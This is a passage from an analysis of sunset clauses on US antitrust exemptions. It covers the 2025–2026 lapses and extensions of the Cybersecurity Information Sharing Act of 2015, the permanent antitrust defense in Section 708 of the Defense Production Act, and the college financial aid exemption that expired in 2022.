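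The second subsection is a savings clause. The act's provisions "shall continue in effect" for any authorized action that took place before the expiry date, and for information obtained through such an action. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) states that earlier sharing in compliance with the act remained protected. A company that warned a rival in August 2025 can still rely on the exemption if someone sues over that warning in 2028. The savings clause preserves both the antitrust exemption, which treats the exchange as no violation of antitrust law, and the act's bar on other suits.

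Because the clause also covers information, a report that a company gave the government in August 2025 did not become open to records requests in October. It is less clear whether the act protected a company that received an indicator in September and passed it on during the lapse. The company could argue that the act still applied to the indicator. An opponent could reply that passing it on was a new action, taken after the protection had ended.

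The act has no grandfather clause. A company that joined a sharing group in 2020 and promised to send it warnings for ten years lost protection for new warnings on the same night as every other company. Congress provided a more gradual end for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorizes a large electronic surveillance program. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that this authority expired earlier in 2026, but that the program can run until March 2027, when its last annual court certification ends.

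### Two lapses and three extensions

The act first expired at the start of a government shutdown, on the same day as most of the Defense Production Act. Congress has restored or extended it three times since then.

| Dates | Status | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force for just under ten years | Passed the act as part of a large spending law |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks | Passed neither a renewal nor a funding bill |
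| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force for eleven weeks | Extended the act in the bill that ended the shutdown |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed for a few days | Missed another funding deadline |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force for almost eight months | Extended the act in a spending law for the rest of the fiscal year |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force for ten weeks | Extended the act in a stopgap funding bill |

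Congress avoided a third lapse in the fall of 2026 by acting early. The Senate passed the stopgap on August 8 and the House approved it by 370 votes to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the bill moved the act's expiry date to December 11. Companies therefore learned roughly four weeks before the old deadline that they would stay protected, but only for ten more weeks.

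On December 8, three days before that date, House appropriators released another stopgap bill. The House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would move the government funding deadline to March 19, 2027, and Matishak reports that it also extends the 2015 act. The Speaker planned a vote for December 9. Williams (2026) explains in *House Releases Government Funding Bill Through March 19* that the Senate would then have to pass identical text by midnight on December 11 to prevent a shutdown. The new period would last fourteen weeks and be the fourth since the original term ended.

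Whether companies were protected for what they shared during the two lapses depends on how the February law renewed the act. That law made no substantive changes and only changed the date in the expiry clause, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The amended clause, as it appears in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1510* (2026), describes a single period from December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2026. Read literally, that period includes both lapses, so the renewal was retroactive in effect.

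A plaintiff could object that courts expect Congress to be clear when it takes away an existing claim, and that a new end date is not clear enough. The savings clause does not resolve the dispute, because it protects only actions that the act authorized, and the two sides would disagree about whether the act authorized anything in October 2025, when it had expired. The companies have the better case, since Congress knew about the gap and kept wording that covers it. But an antitrust plaintiff who suffered a loss in October 2025 has until October 2029 to sue.

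Congress had a clearer option in a bill that Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced during the 2025 shutdown. The bill would have made the protections expressly retroactive, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

### Why a popular law got no long renewal

Support for the act is unusually broad. In May 2025, a coalition of 52 industry organizations urged Congress to renew it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The Trump administration has repeatedly called for a multi-year renewal. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to extend the act through 2035 with some changes. Peters sponsored two bipartisan bills that would also extend it through 2035, one without any other changes.

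Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible for the act, was the obstacle to a long renewal. He told Roll Call in the fall of 2026 that he would support one if it included an amendment he had been proposing for more than two years. The amendment would bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, for instance by sending agents to their headquarters. Paul was angry about the cybersecurity agency's contacts with online platforms over posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. In 2025 he canceled a committee meeting at which Peters expected members to take up the renewal. Peters accused him of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials.

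The act permits companies to exchange technical information about attacks. It gives officials no power to demand the removal of a post, and letting it expire would not stop an official from calling a social media company. Paul's concern about official pressure on speech is serious, but it has little to do with how companies use the act. The deadline let him press that concern through a bill that many other people needed.

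The committee chairman would have needed a majority to add his amendment to a permanent act, but because this act was expiring, he only had to hold up its renewal. A Senate chairman decides which bills the committee considers, and although party leaders can bypass a committee, doing so takes days of floor time unless every senator agrees. In Oh's model of temporary laws, renewal depends on whether key legislators would accept the policy that returns at expiry. The model correctly suggests that a popular law will come back after a lapse, but it doesn't explain the chairman's large influence on how long the law was renewed for.

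Attaching an extension of the act to a funding bill offered a way around Paul, since few senators will close the government over a provision of this kind. But funding bills are poorly suited to a ten-year renewal. Negotiators usually give such additions the same end date as the funding, and they seldom use a stopgap to settle a long dispute over a chairman's objection. Relying on funding bills also exposed the act to fights over matters such as health insurance and military spending, and both lapses began when government funding ran out.

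In November 2026, business groups began a campaign to renew the law another way, by adding a renewal to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as "must-pass" legislation (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The campaign involved 35 industry groups (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Banks and utilities were among the industries that wanted protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

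This lobbying gives some support to Kysar's argument that expiring laws create repeat business. After the February extension, the law firm blog Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* described a "brief reprieve" and recommended further advocacy, either directly or through industry associations and law firms. But there is no sign that legislators kept the terms short to collect contributions, and Paul publicly demanded a change in policy. His leverage affected the companies mainly by creating uncertainty and taking up their lobbyists' time.

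The deadlock may end in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, co-sponsored Peters's bill to extend the act without changes. A long renewal would then result more from the midterm elections than from anything Congress had learned about the act.

### Whether the deadline produced a review

The 2025 deadline prompted parts of Congress to re-examine the act. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it in May 2025, and the full committee later approved amendments along with a new expiry date. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, set out options on the length of a renewal, the act's definitions and whether sharing should remain voluntary. This was more than the formality that critics of sunset clauses describe, but none of the committee's amendments became law, and each of the three extensions changed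 only the expiry date.

The act's definitions have attracted the most attention. Attackers now target *operational technology* (computers that control physical equipment such as gas pipelines and dams) and edge devices (such as home routers, which connect one network to another). According to the Congressional Research Service, the definitions do not explicitly cover these technologies, and the act does not specifically address artificial intelligence. Congress could add each new category by name or adopt more general wording that would also cover later inventions.

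The gap may be smaller than this suggests. The original 2015 definition of an information system expressly included industrial control systems. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need for AI. He would still like Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of an AI model on the original's answers. An express definition would help a cautious lawyer even if the general wording already covered the case.

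Daniel wants Congress to renew the act unchanged for a medium term, to give itself time to make these updates. His position falls between the two rival claims about sunset clauses, because it keeps a deadline to prompt revision but gives companies more than a few months of certainty. Industry's preferred date of 2035 would give companies more certainty, but extending the act unchanged until then could leave them relying on wording from 2015 for a second decade.

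Congress can also amend the act well before a deadline. In December 2022, almost three years before the act was due to expire, Congress replaced several of its definitions, including those of a cyber threat indicator and a defensive measure, through that year's defense policy law, according to the amendment notes at Counsel Stack. The change mostly gave several cybersecurity statutes a common vocabulary, so it does not prove that Congress would have updated the act for AI without a deadline. Since the deadline arrived, the dispute over renewal has held up changes that otherwise have wide support.

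The most regular scrutiny has come from another part of the act, which requires the inspectors general of seven federal departments and agencies to report to Congress every two years. Inspectors general are internal watchdogs with some independence from the officials they examine. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have not found in recent reviews that anyone shared personal information in violation of the act. This is useful because privacy was one of the main objections to the bill in 2015.

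The reviews have been less favorable about the government's own program. Automated Indicator Sharing, which DHS runs under the act, sends indicators from a government server directly to participants' security equipment within moments. The DHS inspector general reported in 2024 that use of the program had fallen sharply between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The act was in force throughout those years, so a loss of legal protection cannot explain the decline. An antitrust exemption also does nothing to make government agencies contribute, and they supply most of the program's indicators.

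A serious renewal debate would have asked why the program shrank and whether the act needed something besides legal protection, but the three extensions left both questions open. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of requiring some companies, such as cloud providers or hospitals, to share indicators. A separate law, passed in 2022, requires certain companies to report serious incidents and ransom payments to the government. Those reports cover attacks that have already happened, whereas indicators can help others prevent the next one.

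The reporting duty also reveals little about the antitrust exemption. The inspectors examine how government agencies handle the information they send and receive. Companies do not have to file a record when they exchange indicators privately, or tell anyone that they relied on the exemption. Legislators who wanted to know how often competitors used it, or whether any had abused it, would have had to depend on the companies' own accounts. The same lack of information weakened the review of surveillance powers.

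### What companies did during the lapses

Predictions about the effects of expiry are easier to find than measurements. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might be less willing to share threat information with the government and each other, and that the market for cybersecurity services to other companies "may collapse" without the act's explicit permissions. A security firm that monitors a client's network reads some of the client's traffic, and the act removes doubt about whether that is legal. When the Congressional Research Service updated its paper in May 2026, after both lapses, it still described these effects as possibilities and gave no figures for what had happened.

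Law firms wrote mainly about uncertainty. Three days after the act first expired, Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) told clients that the lapse had created additional legal uncertainty, and listed the antitrust exemption among the lost protections. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* described a quiet change in how organizations should approach sharing. Even after the November extension, the firm recommended that companies keep evaluating their practices, because the legal framework might change or arrive late. The firm did not tell companies to stop sharing, but its advice meant that lawyers would need to review what had been a routine exchange.

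Such memos are weak evidence of how companies behave. Law firms publish them partly to attract clients, and a client may read a warning about uncertainty and carry on as before. A company that already shares hundreds of indicators a day automatically would keep sharing them unless someone decided to switch the system off.

Daniel gave the most direct account of what companies did. He told Roll Call in the fall of 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term extension. He thought uncertainty about the act's status had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. He also complained that the fight over renewal had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy questions.

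Daniel's testimony deserves some weight because he supported renewal and could be expected to report a steep fall if he had seen one. But his group, the Cyber Threat Alliance, is a favorable sample, because its members had already agreed to contribute and built the systems to do so. A hospital or a small utility with one lawyer and no such commitment might have reacted differently. The act was also in force for most of the year he described, so his remark is weak evidence about the six weeks when it was not.

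If Daniel is right about newcomers, the damage would be slow and hard to see, because total sharing could stay level while the number of participants stopped growing. Organizations that have not yet joined, such as some hospitals, have the most to gain from a clear statute because they are least able to pay for their own legal analysis. A series of short extensions may discourage them almost as much as a lapse. A company that takes six months to negotiate membership and connect its equipment could not finish within the ten weeks of protection that Congress granted in the fall of 2026.

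The timing of the lapses makes it hard to isolate their effect on the federal side. The first lapse began at almost exactly the same time as a government shutdown, during which the cybersecurity agency sent most of its staff home. A company that sent fewer reports to the government in October 2025 might have feared a lawsuit, or might have doubted that staff were there to read them. Daniel reported that the agency had been issuing fewer alerts over the year, and blamed cuts to its staff and funding. The expiry threatened the technical system less, because DHS had begun to build it under other powers before Congress passed the act.

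A better test needs monthly counts, which sharing groups could supply from their own servers. A drop in October 2025 followed by a recovery would suggest that the loss of protection reduced sharing, especially if the pattern appeared among companies that exchange indicators without involving the government. The second lapse began on a Saturday and lasted only a few days, so the counts are unlikely to show any effect from it.

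The limited evidence resembles the history of the research tax credit more than that of wind power. Existing participants seem to have kept sharing, perhaps because sharing takes little effort once the system is running and because they expected Congress to restore the act retroactively. They also had a strong reason to continue, since a company that stops sending warnings may stop receiving them.

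### How much the antitrust exemption mattered

All the protections ended together, so even a clear fall in sharing would not show how much the antitrust exemption mattered. A company worried about privacy suits would have cut back on sharing just as one worried about antitrust would. There are good reasons to think the antitrust risk was the smaller of the two.

In April 2014, twenty months before Congress passed the act, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies would apply the rule of reason and look at what companies exchanged and why. Threat information, such as the signature of a malicious file, is usually technical and differs from the prices, costs and business plans that help rivals coordinate. Sharing it can also make networks safer and reduce the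 cost of protecting them. The statement built on a 2000 letter in which the Justice Department had declined to challenge a similar exchange among energy companies.

If the agencies' analysis is correct, the exemption mostly covers conduct that was already legal. A company that sent rivals the address of a malicious server during the lapse would probably have won an antitrust case anyway. Some lawyers also seem to rank the exemption low. After the February renewal, Inside Privacy's list of important protections in the act included disclosure, liability and legal privileges but not antitrust. Mayer Brown's list did include antitrust, so the omission proves little, but it would be surprising if antitrust had been the main worry.

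The exemption gives companies protection that the statement cannot, because agency guidance does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The statement also relied on the agencies' general guidelines on competitor collaboration, which they withdrew in December 2024. The withdrawal did not make threat sharing illegal, and the statement's reasoning remains persuasive. But a company that relied on the statement in October 2025 had the agencies' view of the law in place of the statute it could have cited a month earlier.

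The exemption matters more when companies do more than share technical warnings. Suppose several cloud providers learn of a serious flaw and want to agree on when to announce it, so that attackers cannot use the first announcement against the slower companies. Sharing information about the flaw fits comfortably within the 2014 statement. The shared timetable looks more like a joint decision about how to compete, so a lawyer might hesitate to approve it, although a court would probably see the benefit to customers. While the act is in force, the providers have a better argument because it protects assistance with limiting a threat, but it does not expressly protect agreements on timing.

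The same distinction limits what the 2025 lapse can show about AI safety agreements. Several AI bills of 2026 borrow the act's definitions, and an exemption for developers who warn each other of attacks could probably lapse for six weeks without much harm to existing exchanges. But the act's first decade and its two lapses did not test how companies would treat a promise among rivals to hold back a product after the exemption covering that promise had expired.

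## The Defense Production Act: a renewed law with a permanent antitrust defense

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president wide powers over American industry for national defense. Congress passed it in the first months of the Korean War and gave it an expiry date. Congress had renewed it 53 times by 2023, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a Congressional Research Service history (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023). It has since renewed the act three more times.

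The act's antitrust protection does not expire, so the act is a weaker test of what a sunset clause does to an antitrust exemption than it seems. Section 708 gives companies in a voluntary agreement, a government-sponsored plan under which competitors cooperate, a defense against antitrust suits. Most of the act lapses unless Congress votes to renew it, but Section 708 stays in force. Each voluntary agreement, however, ends after five years unless the officials who supervise it renew it.

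### Which parts expire

The act originally had seven titles and now has three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), four sections in those titles are not subject to the sunset clause.

| Part of the act | What it does | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before other orders | Yes, except section 104, which limits wage and price controls |
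| Title III | Pays for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies | Yes |
| Section 707 | Shields companies from damages for obeying an order under the act | No |
| Section 708 | Gives members of voluntary agreements a defense against antitrust suits | No |
| Section 721 | Lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security | No |
| Most of Title VII | Defines terms and lets the government demand information from companies | Yes |

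Sections 707 and 708 protect companies that did what the government asked. A manufacturer that delays a private customer's order to fill a military one needs to know that the customer cannot win damages later. If that protection could lapse, companies would have a reason to hesitate before complying.

### How Congress changed the antitrust defense

Under the 1950 version of section 708, the antitrust laws did not apply to what companies did under a voluntary agreement if the president had asked them to act and found that this served the national defense. The main safeguard was that only a Senate-confirmed official could make the request on the president's behalf, and only after obtaining the attorney general's approval.

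Congress narrowed this protection when it renewed the act in 1955. New agreements could protect only exchanges of technical information, patents, materials and staff among companies that made military equipment. But Congress grandfathered the agreements that officials had already approved, so large American oil companies could still use an older agreement on foreign oil supply to plan emergency shipments together after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956. In 1958 the Justice Department prosecuted 29 oil companies over price increases during the crisis, but a federal judge acquitted them in 1960.

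In 1975 Congress rewrote the section and replaced the exemption with a defense. Conduct covered by an exemption, such as the one in the 2015 cybersecurity law, does not violate antitrust law. With a defense, a company that is sued must prove that it acted within an approved agreement and followed the rules. It loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that its purpose was to violate the antitrust laws. The rewrite also required public notice, transcripts and a time limit for each agreement. It again allowed agreements on subjects other than military equipment, which the 1955 version had not.

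Congress most likely removed section 708 from the sunset clause in the same 1975 law, perhaps because companies will not join an emergency plan if their protection might expire before the emergency arrives. Each agreement now had its own expiry date, so Congress could make the underlying defense permanent without letting old agreements run forever.

In the early 1990s Congress tightened the section by adding that the defense fails unless the president or a delegate has authorized and actively supervised the agreement. In 2009 it loosened the section. Until then, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, agreements had to serve preparedness programs and the expansion of supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand." The 2009 law replaced that wording with "national defense," a term the act defines broadly enough to include disaster relief. It also lengthened each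 agreement's term from two years to five, so officials would have to justify a ten-year program once after its original approval instead of four times.

### How a voluntary agreement begins and ends

The procedure in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires several findings before companies get the full defense:

1. The president finds that circumstances could directly threaten national defense or preparations for it, and can delegate the remaining work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
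2. That official consults the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to approach them.
3. Companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs and representatives of the attorney general and the FTC attend. The agency announces each meeting a week ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript. The public can attend unless the agency has a legal reason to close the meeting, such as the protection of trade secrets.
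4. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC, finds in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that the government could not reasonably achieve it without any agreement. The agreement takes effect once the attorney general has published this finding.
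6. Just before the fifth year ends, the sponsoring official and the attorney general must make and publish the same findings again. If either declines, the agreement expires.

The attorney general's finding applies the 1979 recommendation of President Carter's antitrust commission to choose the means that harm competition least. The attorney general and the FTC must also monitor an agreement while it runs, and the attorney general can change or end it at any time. The defense covers suits under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It also covers the drafting stage, so a company that attends the official meetings in good faith can speak to its rivals before final approval.

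When an agreement ends, the defense stops covering new conduct but still covers what the members did earlier. Suppose two oxygen suppliers divided emergency deliveries to hospitals under an approved plan in July, and the agreement expired in August. If a hospital sues three years later over the July deliveries, the suppliers can still use the defense. If they kept dividing deliveries in September, ordinary antitrust law would apply to that conduct, and dividing customers between rivals is usually illegal per se. Section 708 therefore works as a savings clause but does not grandfather an agreement beyond its term.

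When officials rather than Congress decide whether to renew an agreement, a committee chairman cannot block the renewal to force a change in an unrelated policy, and a government shutdown does not end the protection. The officials are also supposed to examine one agreement on its merits, whereas Congress votes on a whole act or a spending bill. The disadvantage is that the reviewers belong to the same administration. Officials at the sponsoring agency want their program to continue, and the attorney general can be fired by the president, who may have asked for the agreement.

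The Maritime Administration has repeatedly renewed the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which dates from 1997, when the term was still two years. Under the agreement, shipping companies promise to provide ships and port capacity in a war, and in return get priority for the military's peacetime cargo. Short terms evidently did not stop carriers from joining. But the carriers already owned their ships and earned peacetime business in return, so their willingness to join is weaker evidence about companies that would have to build something new and recover its cost over a decade.

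### The pandemic agreement of 2020

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals were running out of masks, gowns and ventilators. If distributors had all competed for the same orders, some cities might have received too much while others received nothing. But an agreement among them on who would supply which region could have looked like an illegal division of markets.

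President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020. FEMA held a public meeting on a draft agreement on May 21, and the final version took effect on August 17. It allowed manufacturers and distributors to plan production and distribution with the government in a pandemic. To settle who would do what, FEMA and the companies also needed a plan of action, a more detailed document that goes through its own approval. They completed the first, for protective equipment such as masks, on December 7, almost nine months after the emergency began. Four more followed on May 24, 2021, for diagnostic tests, drugs, medical devices and medical gases.

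Companies began cooperating before this process was complete. In early April 2020, more than four months before the agreement, the Justice Department wrote to five large medical distributors that it did not intend to challenge their work with FEMA on protective equipment. Unlike the agreement's defense, the letter could not bind private plaintiffs or the states, but it was available when the shortage was at its worst. The safeguards in section 708 take time, and in this emergency the government relied on a weaker form of protection in the meantime.

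FEMA announced meetings under the plans through 2021 and beyond, many of them closed to the public because companies would discuss confidential business information. The number of meetings is a poor measure of how much companies used the antitrust defense, because a meeting where each company reports its stocks to FEMA may need much less protection than a single decision about who supplies which hospitals. The published notices show that meetings took place but include little about what the members decided.

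Some members of Congress doubted that FEMA was equipped to use the act on its own or to coordinate other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). FEMA acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff, which may have added to confusion among agencies. If an exemption depends on active supervision, a company could lose its defense if the government does not provide that supervision.

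The agreement's five-year term ran until August 17, 2025, more than two years after the federal public health emergency ended. To continue it after that, FEMA would have had to certify that it was still necessary, and the attorney general would have had to repeat the finding on competition. The four plans of action of May 2021 had their own terms, which would have lasted until May 2026. But the act defines a plan as a way to carry out an existing agreement, so a company that relied on the medical gases plan after the main agreement expired would have had a weak case.

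### What the renewals changed

Congress thoroughly revised the act in some renewals and changed only the expiry date in others. The table lists some of the most informative renewals.

| Renewal | New expiry date | What else Congress changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | June 30, 1955 | Let four of the seven titles end |
| 1955 | June 30, 1956 | Narrowed the antitrust exemption for new agreements |
| 1975 | September 30, 1977 | Replaced the exemption with a defense and set a term for each agreement |
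| 1991 | September 30, 1991 | Covered a ten-month lapse and made the power over foreign takeovers permanent |
| 2008 | September 30, 2009 | Nothing of substance |
| 2009 | September 30, 2014 | Widened voluntary agreements, lengthened their terms and created an oversight committee |
| 2014 | September 30, 2019 | Limited the oversight committee's reports to Title I |
| 2018 | September 30, 2025 | Little in the parts that expire |
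| November 2025 | January 30, 2026 | No general revision |
| December 2025 | September 30, 2026 | No general revision |
| September 2026 | December 11, 2026 | No general revision |

The 1953 renewal is the clearest case of a sunset clause removing powers that the country no longer needed. Congress kept the powers over defense orders and production but let four titles expire, which had allowed the government to seize property, control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict credit. Congress already knew the controls were unpopular, since President Eisenhower had opposed them and began to lift them soon after taking office. The war was also close to its end. But the sunset clause meant that supporters of the controls needed a majority to keep them. If the controls had been permanent, a later president might have inherited them. Congress did not formally repeal the text of the expired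 titles until 2009.

The one-year extension of 2008 is some evidence that stopgaps can be useful. The Congressional Research Service notes that a short extension can give legislators time to work on amendments, and Congress did pass a general revision in 2009. The extensions since 2025 have also given Congress time, but it has not yet passed a revision.

A renewal can also weaken oversight. The original act created a joint committee of the House and Senate to review how the government used the act's powers. Congress last funded the committee's staff in 1977, according to Neenan and Nicastro, but kept renewing the act. The 2009 law created a committee of executive officials to advise the president and report to Congress on all uses of the act. No president appointed the executive director the law called for, and in 2014 Congress dropped the position and cut back the reports. Those reports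 would have helped legislators at the next deadline. In 2018 Congress extended the act by six years, the longest of the recent extensions.

Congress does not always neglect permanent provisions, and in this act public controversy led to more revision than the expiry deadline did. Section 721 has had no expiry date since 1991, yet Congress overhauled it in 2007, after a public dispute over a Dubai company's purchase of port operations, and again in 2018, amid concern about Chinese investment. The defense bill that contained the 2018 overhaul did little more to the act's expiring parts than extend their expiry date.

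Section 708 doesn't clearly support either side of the debate over expiry dates. Congress amended it in the early 1990s and in 2009, after it had become permanent, but both times while renewing the surrounding act. The deadline for the other titles may have given legislators an occasion to amend a section they would otherwise have ignored. A permanent exemption in a separate statute might get less attention.

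### What kept working during the lapses

The act expired on October 20, 1990, while the United States was preparing for war with Iraq, and Congress did not renew it until August 17, 1991, almost six months after the fighting stopped. The renewal took effect retroactively from the day of expiry. During the gap, the president used older laws to place priority orders for the armed forces. Those laws covered military needs but lacked the act's wider reach. The country fought the Gulf War without its main law for such emergencies, so the lapse did not make joint effort impossible. But this workaround depended on the older laws, and companies in a new field might have no substitute.

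The power to block foreign takeovers lapsed too, because it was then subject to the sunset clause. Legislators did not want to lose it again, so they made it permanent in the 1991 renewal. Supporters of sunset clauses would hope for legislators to draw a different lesson from a lapse.

Most of the act next expired on September 30, 2025, the same night as the cybersecurity law. Both lapsed until November 12, when the bill that ended the government shutdown restored them. During the lapse, companies that exchanged cyber threat information lost their statutory exemption for new exchanges, but members of a current voluntary agreement under the act kept their defense. In August 2025, the Department of Energy had announced a voluntary agreement for companies in the nuclear fuel industry. If the sunset clause had covered section 708, those companies would have lost their protection almost as soon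 as they began to use it.

The defense was still partly exposed to the lapse because the four permanent sections do not include section 702, which defines "national defense" and the act's other main terms. An official approving a new agreement on hospital supplies in October 2025 would have had to make the required findings without the definition that brings disaster relief within the act. An agreement already in force needed new findings only if its five-year term ended during the lapse. A drafter who copies this design should therefore make the definitions permanent too.

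Because the antitrust defense continued, neither lapse can show how companies behave when they lose it. A researcher could still use the 2025 lapse to compare activity under voluntary agreements with cyber threat sharing over the same weeks, when both groups faced the same shutdown but only the companies sharing threat information lost their antitrust protection. The comparison would be suggestive at best, because the two activities are very different and few agreements existed.

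### The deadline of December 2026

After the shutdown, the act avoided the second lapse that hit the cybersecurity law. Congress extended the act to September 30, 2026, in the annual defense policy bill of December 2025, well before the January deadline, but did not extend the cybersecurity law in that bill. The two laws had the same deadline and similar political support, and the outcomes differed because their renewals were in different bills.

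The next stopgap extended the laws together again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives each law a single sentence that replaces September 30, 2026, with December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6, and the president signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. That left the act just over three months before it expired. The stopgap also barred the use of defense funds to start new production and held most programs at the previous year's spending level. The Defense Department had asked for about $30.4 billion for activities under the act in fiscal year 2027. The renewed powers are of limited use for building factories if the funding depends on the same short extensions.

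The short term has not kept the government from using the act. In October 2026, with seven weeks left in that term, President Trump declared that energy production shortfalls threatened national defense and invoked the act to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). The president can invoke a power the day before it expires, but a company asked to invest in response has to consider what happens after it expires.

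A House bill, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would provide a longer renewal, extending the expiring parts to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. Supporters also drafted an amendment to add H.R. 7688's contents to the annual defense bill, and the House Rules Committee (2026) published the amendment in June.

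The bill is the best recent evidence that a deadline can produce a real review, because many of its provisions respond to how presidents have used the act. It would let the president require companies to put government orders first only in a declared emergency or disaster. Subsidies would end after one year unless the president justified a short renewal. After the Defense Department agreed in 2025 to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, the committee proposed keeping any stake the government acquires under the act below 15 percent of a company's shares. The bill would restore broader reporting to Congress. The committee supported it unanimously, but in the months after the vote Congress enacted only a new expiry date.

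The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would keep Section 708 permanent but loosen some of its safeguards. Officials would still have to consult the attorney general and the FTC before approaching companies, but no longer ten days in advance. The bill would also delete the paragraphs that require advance notice, transcripts, and the presence of the attorney general's and FTC's representatives when companies draft an agreement. It would keep the separate rules for meetings that carry out an approved agreement. These changes could shorten a process that took five months in 2020, but they would also remove independent observers while rivals decide what they will do together.

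In return, the committee that oversees the act would have to publish descriptions of voluntary agreements online, including their members, goals and terms "as the Committee determines appropriate." Agencies would also report how they had used section 708 to support their plans. The public would learn more about finished agreements, but a summary would not show everything competitors said to each other, as a transcript would.

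The bill would also send every civil suit "challenging an action taken under this Act" to a single federal appeals court in Washington. The drafters probably had suits against the government in mind, but a company sued by a customer over a voluntary agreement might argue that the wording also covers its own conduct. If a court agreed, the customer could not bring the antitrust claim in an ordinary trial court. A judge would have good reason to reject that reading, because an appeals court is badly placed to hear witnesses or calculate triple damages. Congress could settle the question now by excluding antitrust suits from the provision.

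## The college financial aid exemption that Congress let expire in 2022

Section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act of 1994 allowed colleges to agree on how to calculate what a student's family could afford to pay. Unlike the antitrust defense in the Defense Production Act, it had an expiry date of its own. Congress extended it four times, then let it expire on September 30, 2022. Almost nine months before that, former students sued a group of universities that relied on it, claiming that the universities did not meet its conditions.

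### The case against the Ivy League and MIT

American private colleges charge a list price and reduce it for many students with grants from their own funds. From the mid-1950s, several groups of prestigious colleges agreed to give these grants only to students who needed them and to measure need in the same way. One group, called Overlap, consisted of the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When more than one member admitted the same student, those members also agreed on how much the family should contribute. A student choosing between Yale and MIT would therefore pay about the same at either.

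The House Judiciary Committee's *Need-Based Educational Aid Antitrust Protection Act of 1997* (1997) sets out the case for agreements to limit grants. If colleges had to compete by offering grants, the strongest applicants would get more than they needed and other students would get less or nothing. The objection is that a grant is a discount, so an agreement to limit grants raises the price for students the colleges would otherwise have competed for.

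The Justice Department sued the nine universities for price fixing in 1991. The Ivy League universities settled that year and gave up the practice. MIT went to trial and lost in 1992, although the judge invited Congress to find a solution. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1993. It agreed that antitrust law applied to financial aid, according to *Higher Education* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. But it told the trial judge to give more weight to MIT's justifications and to ask whether the colleges could have achieved the same social benefits with less harm to competition. The parties settled before the judge reconsidered the case, so the courts never finally decided whether the agreements were legal.

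### Six laws in thirty years

Congress passed the first exemption in 1992, while MIT was still in court, and limited it to two years. Section 568 replaced it in 1994 and broadly followed the terms of the MIT settlement. It covered only colleges that admitted all their students "on a need-blind basis," meaning without considering their finances. These colleges could agree to award aid only for need, to measure need by common principles and to use the same application form. They could also exchange an applicant's financial data once, through a third party. They could not agree on how much to offer a particular student, as the Overlap members had done.

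| Law | New expiry date | What Congress changed besides the date |
|---|---|---|
| Higher Education Amendments of 1992 | September 30, 1994 | Created the exemption |
| Improving America's Schools Act of 1994 | September 30, 1997 | Added the shared form and the data exchange |
| Need-Based Educational Aid Antitrust Protection Act of 1997 | September 30, 2001 | Nothing of substance |
| Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2001 | September 30, 2008 | Ordered a study of the exemption's effects |
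| Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2008 | September 30, 2015 | Nothing |
| Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2015 | September 30, 2022 | Removed the data exchange |

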